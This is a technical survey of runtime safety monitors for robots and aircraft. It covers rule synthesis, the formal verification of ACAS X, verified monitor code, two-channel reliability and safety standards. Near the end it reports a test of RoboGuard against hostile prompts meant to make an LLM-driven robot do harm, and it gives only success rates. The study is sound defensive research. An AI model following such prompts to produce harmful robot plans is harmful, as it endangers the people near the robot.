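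Another remedy is to require only the functions that the robot needs. Universal permissiveness normally requires every harmless state to stay reachable, including states with no practical use. Masson lets engineers define a function f as a group of states and require AG EF f, meaning that the robot can always get back to at least one of them. If this requirement is still too strict, they can accept a weaker version of the function, such as driving slowly, allow an intervention to end the function permanently, or drop the function. LAAS-CNRS considers such task-specific requirements very useful because universal permissiveness often makes a search fail.

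For the SAPHARI robot's arm, Masson required four functions: driving slowly, driving at cruising speed, folding the arm and extending it. SMOF then accepted a rule set that uses only the brake, without an arm lock. This rule set works only if the robot can cruise below V0 − m, which depends on a number that the engineers supply. Machin and colleagues describe V0 as a very slow speed. If the robot needs to cruise faster than V0 − m, it needs the arm lock.

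The third remedy is to suggest new interventions. The procedure starts with imaginary interventions that block only the steps into a catastrophic state, then replaces them with more realistic ones that each affect a single variable. Engineers discard those they cannot build. Masson had not yet programmed this procedure, but worked through the tilted-box example by hand. It produced four interventions and eight rule sets, including the known solution of stopping the arm's rotation and locking the gripper. Another suggestion was to open the gripper, so that the robot would drop the box instead of holding it tilted. A separate invariant forbids dropping boxes, so the consistency check would have revealed the conflict.

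### What the method takes for granted

SMOF assumes perfect sensors, so its proofs do not cover a scanner that misses a person. The runway robot's model also assumes that low obstacles stay still. This is reasonable on a closed runway, but in a shopping centre a fallen toddler might count as a low obstacle and could move.

The catastrophic states may also leave out some injuries. In the runway model, contact with a stationary robot is harmless, since the operator has to be able to touch it. But Masson cites a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues, which found that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing a person against an object. Stopping the robot can then keep the person trapped, a danger that cannot be represented in a model where every stopped robot is safe.

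The method is also limited to comparing each variable with fixed thresholds. The delivery robot from the earlier braking example needs 1.6 m of clear floor at 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s it needs only about 0.21 m, but a single threshold would have to be 1.6 m at every speed. Engineers can add more speed bands, which makes the model larger, or have the monitor calculate the spare stopping distance and compare that with a threshold.

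Treating invariants one at a time keeps each model small enough for a person to check. However, the best rules for each hazard may not work best together. If the merged rules conflict or restrict the robot too much, the engineers have to choose other rule sets and check again.

LAAS-CNRS reports a third industrial application, a livestock-feeding robot from the company Kuhn. The project's own list, LAAS-CNRS's *Publications*, ends with Masson's 2019 thesis. Members of the group have since worked on the problem that SMOF assumes is already solved. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for perception software that relies on machine learning.

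### Other ways to derive rules

Many engineers write the rules themselves. *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Adam, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a small programming language for stating rules and the corrective actions to take when a rule is broken. Experiments showed that it can enforce safe behaviour in existing robot software. The language makes rules easier to write and read, but engineers still have to decide which rules the robot needs.

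Other methods also start from a hazard analysis. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* describes one that considers the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings at the time of each hazard. In *Building Safer Robots* (2012), Woodman and colleagues use HAZOP and then choose the rules by intuition. Machin and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has the advantage over theirs of accounting for uncertain sensor readings. But it does not treat permissiveness as an explicit requirement, so engineers could fail to notice that a rule set prevents the robot from doing its job.

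Software can also infer invariants from recordings of a robot at work. Masson describes a 2017 project by Jiang and colleagues that inferred the rule "the drone can only land if the platform is horizontal". This method can reveal conditions that nobody had written down, but it requires extensive testing, and the recordings don't show whether a condition keeps people safe or merely happened to hold in every test. If every test took place on a dry floor, "the floor is dry" would also look like an invariant.

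## How can the monitor itself be verified?

A model checker that confirms the SAPHARI robot's arm rules has examined six states in a model. The real robot could still hit someone if a programmer made a mistake when turning the rules into code, or if the main controller had a way to drive the motors without going through the monitor. "The monitor is correct" is really five claims, and evidence for one of them does not support the others:

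| Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| The rules keep the machine safe in the model | A proof by a model checker or theorem prover |
| The code implements the rules | Code generated from the rules by a verified translator |
| The model fits the real machine and its surroundings | Measurements, and checks while the machine runs |
| The main controller cannot bypass the monitor | Inspection of the wiring, proof that programs cannot alter each other's memory |
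| The backup works when called | Regular tests |

### Proving a rule for aircraft

A model checker cannot list every encounter between two aircraft the way it lists the arm's six states. Engineers instead need a symbolic proof, which they check with a program called a theorem prover.

The best-known example concerns ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It picks the advisory using a table of scores, which an optimisation program calculated in advance to make near collisions rare without disturbing pilots too often. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

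The ACAS X table of advisories is far too large to prove safe directly. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead proves that a simple rule identifies safe advisories, then compares the table with that rule. The table corresponds to a main controller and the rule to a monitor.

Under the rule, an advisory is safe if no flight path that obeys it leads to a near collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the gap is closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, and a quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared. At that acceleration, the aircraft gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes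 to reach the required climb rate, then needs another 2.45 seconds to bring the total to 100 feet. In those 5.55 seconds, the gap closes by about 4,440 feet. At least 500 feet must be left, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,940 feet apart.

This assumes that the pilot reacts at once. The full model gives the pilot five seconds to react, during which the aircraft may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity. Recovering from that dive takes so long that the safe distance grows to about 24,300 feet.

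The theorem is that if the first advisory is safe and ACAS X only changes to another safe one, no near collision occurs, however often the advice changes. Because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers, it also covers other speeds, accelerations and minimum distances. Jeannin and colleagues wrote the rule in two ways, one easy to reason about and one quick to calculate, and proved them equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reworks this proof so that safety carries over from one version to the other.

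### What the comparison found

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advice for all 648.6 billion situations it covers. Assuming a three-second reaction, they found about 15 billion counterexamples (2.3%), in which the table's advice broke the rule although other advice would have satisfied it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a fuller account, reports the same kind of check on only the 196 billion situations in which no advisory is already in force. There were again about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those situations.

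In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing while another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending. If both carry on, they pass through the same height while still about 1,800 feet apart. A pilot who follows the table's instruction to stop climbing levels off just where the other aircraft arrives about 20 seconds later, and the two pass within 70 feet of each other. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began correcting. They had also found this kind of behaviour in simulations, independently of the proof.

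Many of the counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a follow-up advisory, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on their assumptions about the pilot, or at most 0.14% of the table. In at least 11 billion other situations, no available advice met the rule. A monitor that first checks the advice in one of these situations has no provably safe alternative to switch to, so it has to act earlier.

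Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They did not check the scores that ACAS X calculates in flight, when the situation usually falls between the stored ones and the system interpolates between neighbouring scores. They also assumed that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in whatever way makes a collision hardest to avoid. It still has to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since no strategy is guaranteed to escape a more agile one.

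The proof is therefore much stronger evidence for the rule than for the table. Jeannin and colleagues suggested to the developers that ACAS X could check each advisory against the rule in flight and replace any that failed. The proof would then apply directly to the advice pilots receive, as long as its assumptions held.

### From rules to code

Even if a monitor's rule is correct, a programmer might make a mistake when coding it, such as typing "less than" for "greater than" or confusing feet with metres. One remedy is to generate the code automatically.

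RTLola is a language for specifying monitors. An engineer describes each sensor as a stream of values, defines further streams calculated from these, such as an average over the last two seconds, and states the conditions that trigger an alarm. For a drone that must stay below 120 metres, the specification needs only an altitude stream and one trigger. Schirmer (2025) applies RTLola to drones at the German Aerospace Center in the thesis *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. According to Schirmer, the generated monitor is correct by construction because the translation from specification to executable code has been formally proved. NASA's Copilot similarly turns a specification into C code.

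The proof does not help if the specification contains the wrong altitude, so Schirmer's thesis also includes SpecVerifier, a tool for proving statements about the specification itself.

For machines that move, the translation must also account for rounding, because proofs use exact numbers and computers round them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) builds a chain of proofs from a model of a robot's motion down to the machine code of its monitor. Its example is a slow ground robot that can stop almost instantly. If the robot's top speed is V and the controller runs at least every ε seconds, the robot may drive only if the nearest obstacle is at least εV away. At 0.5 m/s and 0.2 seconds, that is 10 cm. The generated code stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and lets the robot drive only if the rule holds for the whole range, so rounding can make the monitor slightly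 too strict but never too lenient.

Bohrer and colleagues' list of what a user still has to trust includes the cores of two proof systems (about 12,000 lines in total), a hand-written program that reads in the proofs, and the software that solves the arithmetic. This trusted base is much larger than the 10 cm rule, but the proof systems are well tested and used by many other projects, so a mistake in them is less likely than a mistake in code written for a single robot.

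### Checking the model while the machine runs

All these proofs concern a model. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how to derive from the proof the checks a monitor must make during operation to ensure that the proof still applies. If a check fails, the monitor starts a fallback action.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. The controller sets the flow at least every ε seconds, so the inflow f must satisfy

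f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.6, and the controller runs every half second. The inflow may then be at most 0.8 litres per second. ModelPlex produces one check that the controller's command is within this limit, and another that the water level afterwards matches the prediction. If the controller sets the inflow to 0.4 litres per second, the level should be 9.8 litres half a second later. If the sensor reads 9.9, an extra 0.2 litres per second is entering the tank, perhaps through a leaking valve, and the monitor shuts off the inflow.

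The check came in time only because the controller had set a low inflow. At the permitted 0.8 litres per second, the leak would have raised the level to 10.1 litres before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if engineers can state how far the real system may depart from the model. If leaks never exceed 0.2 litres per second, lowering the inflow limit to 0.6 is enough. Without such a bound, the monitor can still detect the problem, but perhaps only after the tank has overflowed.

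Real machines also constantly depart from their models in ways that do not matter. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a shield for a simulated car that was meant to enforce its rules only while the car behaved as the model predicted. The simulator and the model differed so much that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. The researchers therefore relaxed the condition to test only whether the car was still inside the safe set. This kept the shield working but removed most of the test of whether the model was right.

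*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same approach to Autoware, an open-source driving program. The researchers proved that an abstract model is safe and reaches its target, and a monitor checks that the real software stays within set tolerances of the model. Their experiment included finding tolerances that the software meets.

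Probabilistic models are harder to check, because a single surprising event does not show that they are wrong. The method in *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) scores a model's predictions over time, but *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) shows that such scores can miss systematic errors. For example, suppose a robot's wheels slip on 40% of stops on wet floors and never on dry ones, and a quarter of its stops are on wet floors. A model that predicts a 10% chance of slipping at every stop is right on average, so its score shows no problem, but it underestimates the risk on wet floors by a factor of four.

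### Bypasses and broken backups

Computer security engineers have required since the 1970s that a program be unable to bypass its monitor. VeriPhy's proof assumes that the main controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. Engineers can justify this assumption by using an operating-system kernel that provably separates programs, or by giving the monitor its own computer. Schirmer notes that a separate computer keeps a crash in one system from affecting the other, but gives the monitor less access to the machine's internal data and makes the two harder to synchronise. On a robot, the simplest arrangement is to run the motors' power through a switch that only the monitor controls.

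A monitor can also detect a problem correctly and have no effect. The Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 had an independent alarm for low fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that the warning computer ignored this alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The official investigation recommended that the alarm always get through. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly advises that robots that depend on a network have onboard protection that keeps working when remote services fail.

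The backup is hard to trust for a different reason. The machine rarely uses it, so a failure can go unnoticed until the backup is needed. Suppose a brake fails on average once in ten years. If engineers test it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the brake is out of order about 5% of the time. Testing it every morning reduces this to about 0.014%. A proof of the braking rule cannot replace these tests. Testing matters most for monitors that step in at the latest safe moment, like the verified controller that Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues designed, because they leave no time to try something else if the brake fails.

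### Why simplicity pays

Littlewood became interested in the problem through the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems, each able to shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on up to one in a thousand demands, the occasions when the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

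Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

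The probability that both systems fail on a given demand is at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails on that demand and p_B is the probability that B's design is imperfect. We can multiply the two because B's design is either perfect or imperfect on every demand, so knowing which it is does not help predict whether A will fail on a particular one. If p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³, the probability that both fail is at most one in ten million.

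This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of thumb from road testing, engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands. To show by testing the whole system that it fails less than once in ten million demands, they would need 30 million.

The same multiplication is wrong for two complex systems that are merely reliable. Suppose each fails on one demand in a thousand. Multiplying gives one double failure in a million. Now suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, that each system independently fails on a tenth of these, and that neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on one demand in a thousand overall, but both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times the rate that multiplying gives. Having separate teams build the systems does not remove this problem, because a situation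 that is difficult for one team's software is often difficult for the other's.

The figure of one in ten million is an average over the engineers' uncertainty about whether the monitor has a fault. If it does, the system may fail as often as A alone, on one demand in 10,000, and so may every other machine with the same monitor.

Nobody can measure p_B directly either. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed system, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests using the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Making proofs easier to produce should lower p_B, but only the part that comes from faulty code, since code that correctly implements a wrong specification still counts as imperfect.

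### Shared sensors, power and computers

The calculation assumes that the two systems have nothing in common. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of a fault that defeats both, which gives approximately

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. With the earlier numbers, the total is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Shared faults make up 99% of this, so making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would barely reduce the total. Engineers then gain more by giving the monitor its own sensor than by proving its code again.

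Sensors are the most obvious shared part. If the monitor and the main controller use the same laser scanner, as in the simulated nuclear inspection robot, C includes every obstacle the scanner misses. Littlewood and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. Airbus uses differently designed versions of the software for critical flight controls, but the software meant to reject false spikes in one sensor's data had only one version, which worked badly.

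A shared power supply is easier to deal with. Many robots have brakes that springs hold closed and electricity holds open, so losing power stops the robot. On a drone, losing power means a crash, so the monitor needs its own battery, for example to release a parachute. If a shared computer fails, both programs can stop at once, so some designs have a separate clock that triggers a stop if it no longer receives signals from the monitor.

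People can also be a common cause of failure. If the same engineer misunderstands a hazard and writes the requirements for both systems, both will be wrong in the same way. Similarly, an assessor's beliefs about the two systems may be linked, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss in a follow-up to the two-system result. An assessor who sees A fail a test because someone misread the requirements has good reason to trust B less.

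### When the monitor is the hazard

A second system protects against missed interventions but not against unnecessary ones. If the monitor brakes when it should not, the main controller cannot overrule it. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a modest probability of imperfection, such as 10⁻³, is low enough for missed interventions. For unnecessary ones, engineers may need a probability of around 10⁻⁶, unless they can make the consequences mild or show by testing that such interventions are rare.

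In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor on board had considered that rate implausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a fault in the data system and reset the system. The pilots' main instruments went blank for a while. The monitor did exactly what its specification required, so a proof of its code against that specification would have succeeded.

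Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because implausible data are a poor sign of a faulty data system and a reset in flight is dangerous. For the A340, they recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. That would give an early warning, and a false alarm would only make the pilots check the fuel system. More generally, Rushby advises engineers to base the monitored conditions on the argument that the whole aircraft is safe. Certified components nearly always meet their own requirements, so a monitor that rechecks them will rarely find anything.

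### What standards and law require

In aviation, a fully assured monitor lets a manufacturer provide less evidence for the main controller, within limits. Aircraft engineers grade software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Littlewood and Rushby report that under ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can count as a Level A system. Level C still requires a disciplined development process, which is difficult to apply to a neural network.

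The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, is for aircraft functions too complex to certify in the usual way. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the backup, but the complex function can remain largely unassured.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also allows the split. In its 2010 edition, a machine's ordinary control system can stay outside the safety requirements if it is separate from and independent of the safety system. In return, the manufacturer may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for the control system. If the target is one accident in ten million hours, the safety system must therefore work on at least 99 of every 100 demands, however reliable the control system is.

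The machinery standard ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, applies only to the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. When these parts have two channels, engineers use a checklist to score the design on measures such as physical separation and different technologies, which help prevent a single cause from disabling both channels. The design needs at least 65 points out of 100. The checklist makes engineers consider shared faults, but the score is not a measured probability like C. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, builds on these rules. Its 2025 edition sets the reliability required of functions such as protective stops and speed limits. The software that plans the robot's movements does not have to meet these requirements as long as those functions do not depend on it.

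None of these standards explains how to assure a monitor that itself relies on machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, but it offers only guidance and imposes no requirements. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published more detailed objectives for autonomous systems but said they were not yet "proven through use".

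The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer can avoid that assessment by using machine learning only in the main controller and building a conventional monitor. The regulation still restricts the main controller, because a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A monitor can enforce the limits of the movement space with a position sensor and a brake, but the limits of a task are much harder to write as a rule.

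## How does a monitor adapt to its context?

A single speed limit has to be safe at the most dangerous place on a robot's route, such as a doorway where people can step out about half a metre ahead. If a delivery robot can safely pass the doorway at only 0.25 m/s, it must also drive at that speed along 50 metres of empty corridor, which takes 200 seconds instead of the 50 it would take at 1 m/s.

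To recover that time, the monitor needs a signal that distinguishes the corridor from the doorway. Some signals, such as the robot's speed, are easy to measure, but others, such as whether a cup is full, require image recognition, which nobody can verify.

### Keeping clear of people

The usual rule for a robot near people is that it must be able to stop before a walking person can reach it. The distance S it has to keep is

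S = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + C.

w is the person's walking speed, v the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The next two are the distances the robot travels while reacting and while braking. C is an allowance for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². With an allowance of 0.2 m, the distances in metres are:

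| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot reacts | Robot brakes | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

A monitor can also measure the distance to the nearest person and use the formula in reverse to calculate the highest safe speed. With these numbers, the robot may drive at up to 0.72 m/s when the person is 1 m away and up to 1.56 m/s when the person is 2 m away. It has to stand still when the person is within 0.36 m.

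*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler version for a service robot. It adds together the robot's braking distance, the distance an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes, and a buffer. The aim is "passive safety", meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens, though someone can still walk into it. A stricter goal, "passive friendly safety", also leaves other people and vehicles enough room to avoid the collision themselves. A robot that stops in a doorway right in front of a running nurse meets only the first goal, because the nurse has no room to avoid it.

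A heavy load also increases the distance the robot needs. If the load halves the robot's braking rate, that distance rises from 1.30 m to 2.14 m at 1 m/s. Without a weight sensor, the monitor has to use the full-load distance on every trip.

A monitor can also use the person's measured speed, but only together with a limit on how quickly people speed up, and people can reach walking pace in a step or two. Without that limit, the formula gives only 0.50 m for a person standing still and a robot moving at 1 m/s. But a person standing 0.6 m away can start walking at any moment, and would then meet a robot still moving at about 0.65 m/s.

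### Modes and places

Some rules depend on where the machine is or what it is doing. A hospital robot might have a speed limit of 1.5 m/s in corridors and 0.3 m/s in wards. A car's safety layer could ignore vehicles in other lanes if it had data on where the lanes were.

Switching rules creates a danger, because the machine may already be breaking the new rule when it takes effect. If the hospital robot brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 1.08 m to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s. If its position estimate can be off by half a metre, the monitor has to start braking about 1.6 m before the ward.

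A switch is therefore safe only if the machine is already in the new rule's safe set. If the rule changes at a fixed place on a map, the monitor can prepare before the machine gets there. A change without warning is harder to handle, as with the boxes that could appear on the SAPHARI robot's base at any moment. When the machine itself makes the change, the monitor can delay it until the machine is ready. For example, it could keep a gripper from picking up a full cup until the arm has slowed down.

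### Checking the assumptions behind a limit

A limit may also depend on an assumption about the surroundings, and a monitor can check that assumption during operation. Aniculaesei and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an obstacle comes towards a robot along a single lane. They used a model checker to prove that the robot always stops in time if no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s. They then added a monitor that measures the obstacle's speed and makes the robot brake if an obstacle within a certain radius exceeds this speed.

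Aniculaesei and colleagues varied the obstacle's top speed and the radius, and counted collisions. With a large enough radius, the robot also stopped in time for some obstacles faster than the proof covered. Collisions still occurred when the obstacle was much too fast. When the radius was too small, they occurred even with obstacles slower than 0.2 m/s.

For example, suppose the robot needs 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop, and the monitor reacts to obstacles within 2 metres. The robot is then safe if an obstacle takes at least 2 seconds to cover the remaining metre, which means a speed of at most 0.5 m/s. At 0.6 m/s, the monitor detects that the assumption is false, but the obstacle arrives before the robot has stopped. Safety therefore still depends on an assumption about obstacle speed, but a weaker one, with a limit of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The water-tank monitor similarly needed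 a limit on how fast the tank could leak.

This method works only for assumptions that somebody has written down and that a sensor can check, such as "no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s". It doesn't work for an assumption like "the camera software works in this light", because nobody knows in advance which lighting will make the software fail.

### Learning when to trust a camera

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used simulations to find out when TaxiNet fails. TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer.

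Researchers simulated 500 runs of an aircraft between 6 am and 6 pm in different weather, starting it up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft was required to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. From the recordings, a program learned a decision tree that predicts from the current conditions whether the aircraft is about to break this requirement. The tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether it is after noon and whether the sky is clear, so an engineer can read it. When the tree predicts a violation, the monitor hands the steering to a safe controller, which in the simulation was a simple program standing in for a pilot.

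The first monitor used only the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alerts mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer alerts on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks cover the white centreline. The monitor's inputs did not include skid marks. Torfah and colleagues added them, and the second monitor learned to hand over the steering after ten time steps on a stretch with skid marks and to take it back afterwards.

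A learned monitor can thus warn only about conditions that its designers thought to record. The designers discovered the problem with skid marks because the simulated aircraft kept running off the runway, a failure that could damage a real aircraft. A real aircraft would also need to detect skid marks without relying on the network whose errors they cause.

The monitor is not guaranteed to be right. Torfah and colleagues made the learning program penalize missed dangers more than false alarms, so the monitor missed fewer dangers but raised more false alarms. They did not try to eliminate missed dangers, because people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms. This is a good reason if a pilot has to respond to each alarm, but a weaker one if the monitor takes over automatically, although an operator who is annoyed enough can still switch it off.

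Once engineers know when a network fails, they can also repair it. An earlier project retrained TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons. The shadow stopped being a problem, so the system no longer needed a monitor for it.

### Changing what is forbidden

All these monitors adapt how they prevent a fixed kind of failure, but what counts as a failure can also change. For example, a robot arm that sweeps sweets across a table may have to keep them out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow.

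*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture, such as a photograph of sweets in the forbidden corner. Its filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. A second network measures how similar the current scene is to the picture. From this, the filter estimates the usual reachability number, which here is how close the scene would come to the picture even with the best evasive action. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden picture, so a single filter learns to handle many different pictures.

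In the test, a simulated car drove at a constant 1 m/s and had to stay at least 0.5 m from the position shown in the picture. From starting states where a perfect controller would have kept the car safe, the filter's evasive steering did so in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed position. With 250 runs, this difference could easily be chance, but the results suggest that making the constraint adjustable did little to reduce safety. An adjustable filter that received exact positions instead of images succeeded in 98.8% of runs, so most of the failures came from working with images.

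The user can also set how cautious the filter is. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. On a real robot arm, they tested a forbidden region that lay between two regions for which they had trained separate fixed filters. Their filter handled the new region, but none of the fixed filters detected the danger.

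The filter works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data. Wang and colleagues warn that compressing images can discard information about hazards. For example, a model trained on sweeping might keep a cup's position but not whether the cup is full. The condition for switching rules applies here too, because a new picture cannot protect a robot that is already too close to the newly forbidden region to stop.

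*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of reference images to rules about the order of events. To judge whether the gripper is holding an object, the monitor checks whether the current image is close enough to a set of reference images. An engineer can use such checks in a rule that the robot must not drop the object before reaching a deposit box. The monitor raises an alert when the robot breaks a rule, but does not intervene.

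### Carrying a full cup over a laptop

Some dangers depend on what objects are, not only on where they are. A filter that uses only shapes would let a robot carry a full cup of water over an open laptop, because the two never touch. Carrying a dry sponge over the laptop would be fine. Engineers cannot list every dangerous pair of objects in advance, but a language model can often recognise one.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to propose constraints and a conventional filter to enforce them:

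1. Software builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects.
2. The language model answers questions about each object. Is it unsafe to hold the cup above, below or around it? Does the robot need extra caution near it? The model also decides whether the robot may tilt the cup.
3. Software turns the answers into geometry. "Not above the laptop" becomes a forbidden column that rises from the laptop to beyond the robot's reach.
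4. A control barrier filter changes the robot's commands as little as necessary to keep the gripper out of the forbidden regions.

The level of caution determines how fast the arm may approach a boundary. Normally, the filter lets the safety quantity h fall at a rate of up to h². In the demonstration of extra caution, the limit was h²/4, which cut the arm's maximum approach speed to a quarter of its normal value.

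In one test, people steered a robot arm holding a cup of water around a laptop and some books. Without a filter, the arm violated at least one constraint 59% of the time. A filter that used only shapes reduced this to 42%, and the full filter reduced it to zero. The language model had produced the constraints, so these results show that the filter enforces them but not that they are the right constraints.

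Brunke and colleagues separately checked the list against more than 50 constraints written by people. The language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. The rest would restrict the robot needlessly. They had adjusted the questions until the model did well on these examples, so it may miss more in a new kitchen. When they asked for all the constraints at once instead of one at a time, the model found 78%, and 29% of its answers were correct.

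The restrictions did not slow operators down in a small user study, where they moved bottles 132 times an hour with the filter and 120 times without it. The rule against tilting is weaker than the others because the filter balances it against following the operator's command. The rule reduced the gripper's typical rotation speed by about 75%, but it does not guarantee that the water stays in the cup.

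Language models can also help check whole plans. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks plans that a language model writes for a robot. RoboGuard's designers write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes constraints in formal logic. An ordinary program then checks the plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it violates any of them.

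In one experiment, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it from driving into them.

The worst-case test used hostile prompts designed to make the robot do harm. RoboGuard reduced the rate of unsafe plans from 92% to 2.3% for the most effective prompts, and the robot still completed every safe task. In a similar test, failures rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the second model wrote constraints without first reasoning step by step.

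Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the plan always satisfies the constraints, so the remaining failures came from constraints that were missing or wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It checks instructions such as "go to the loading bay" rather than motor commands, so the robot still needs a conventional monitor to brake.

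### Robots that turn images into movements

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so there is no separate plan to check. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to one such model. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Other software then locates the obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and the filter keeps the gripper outside that ellipsoid.

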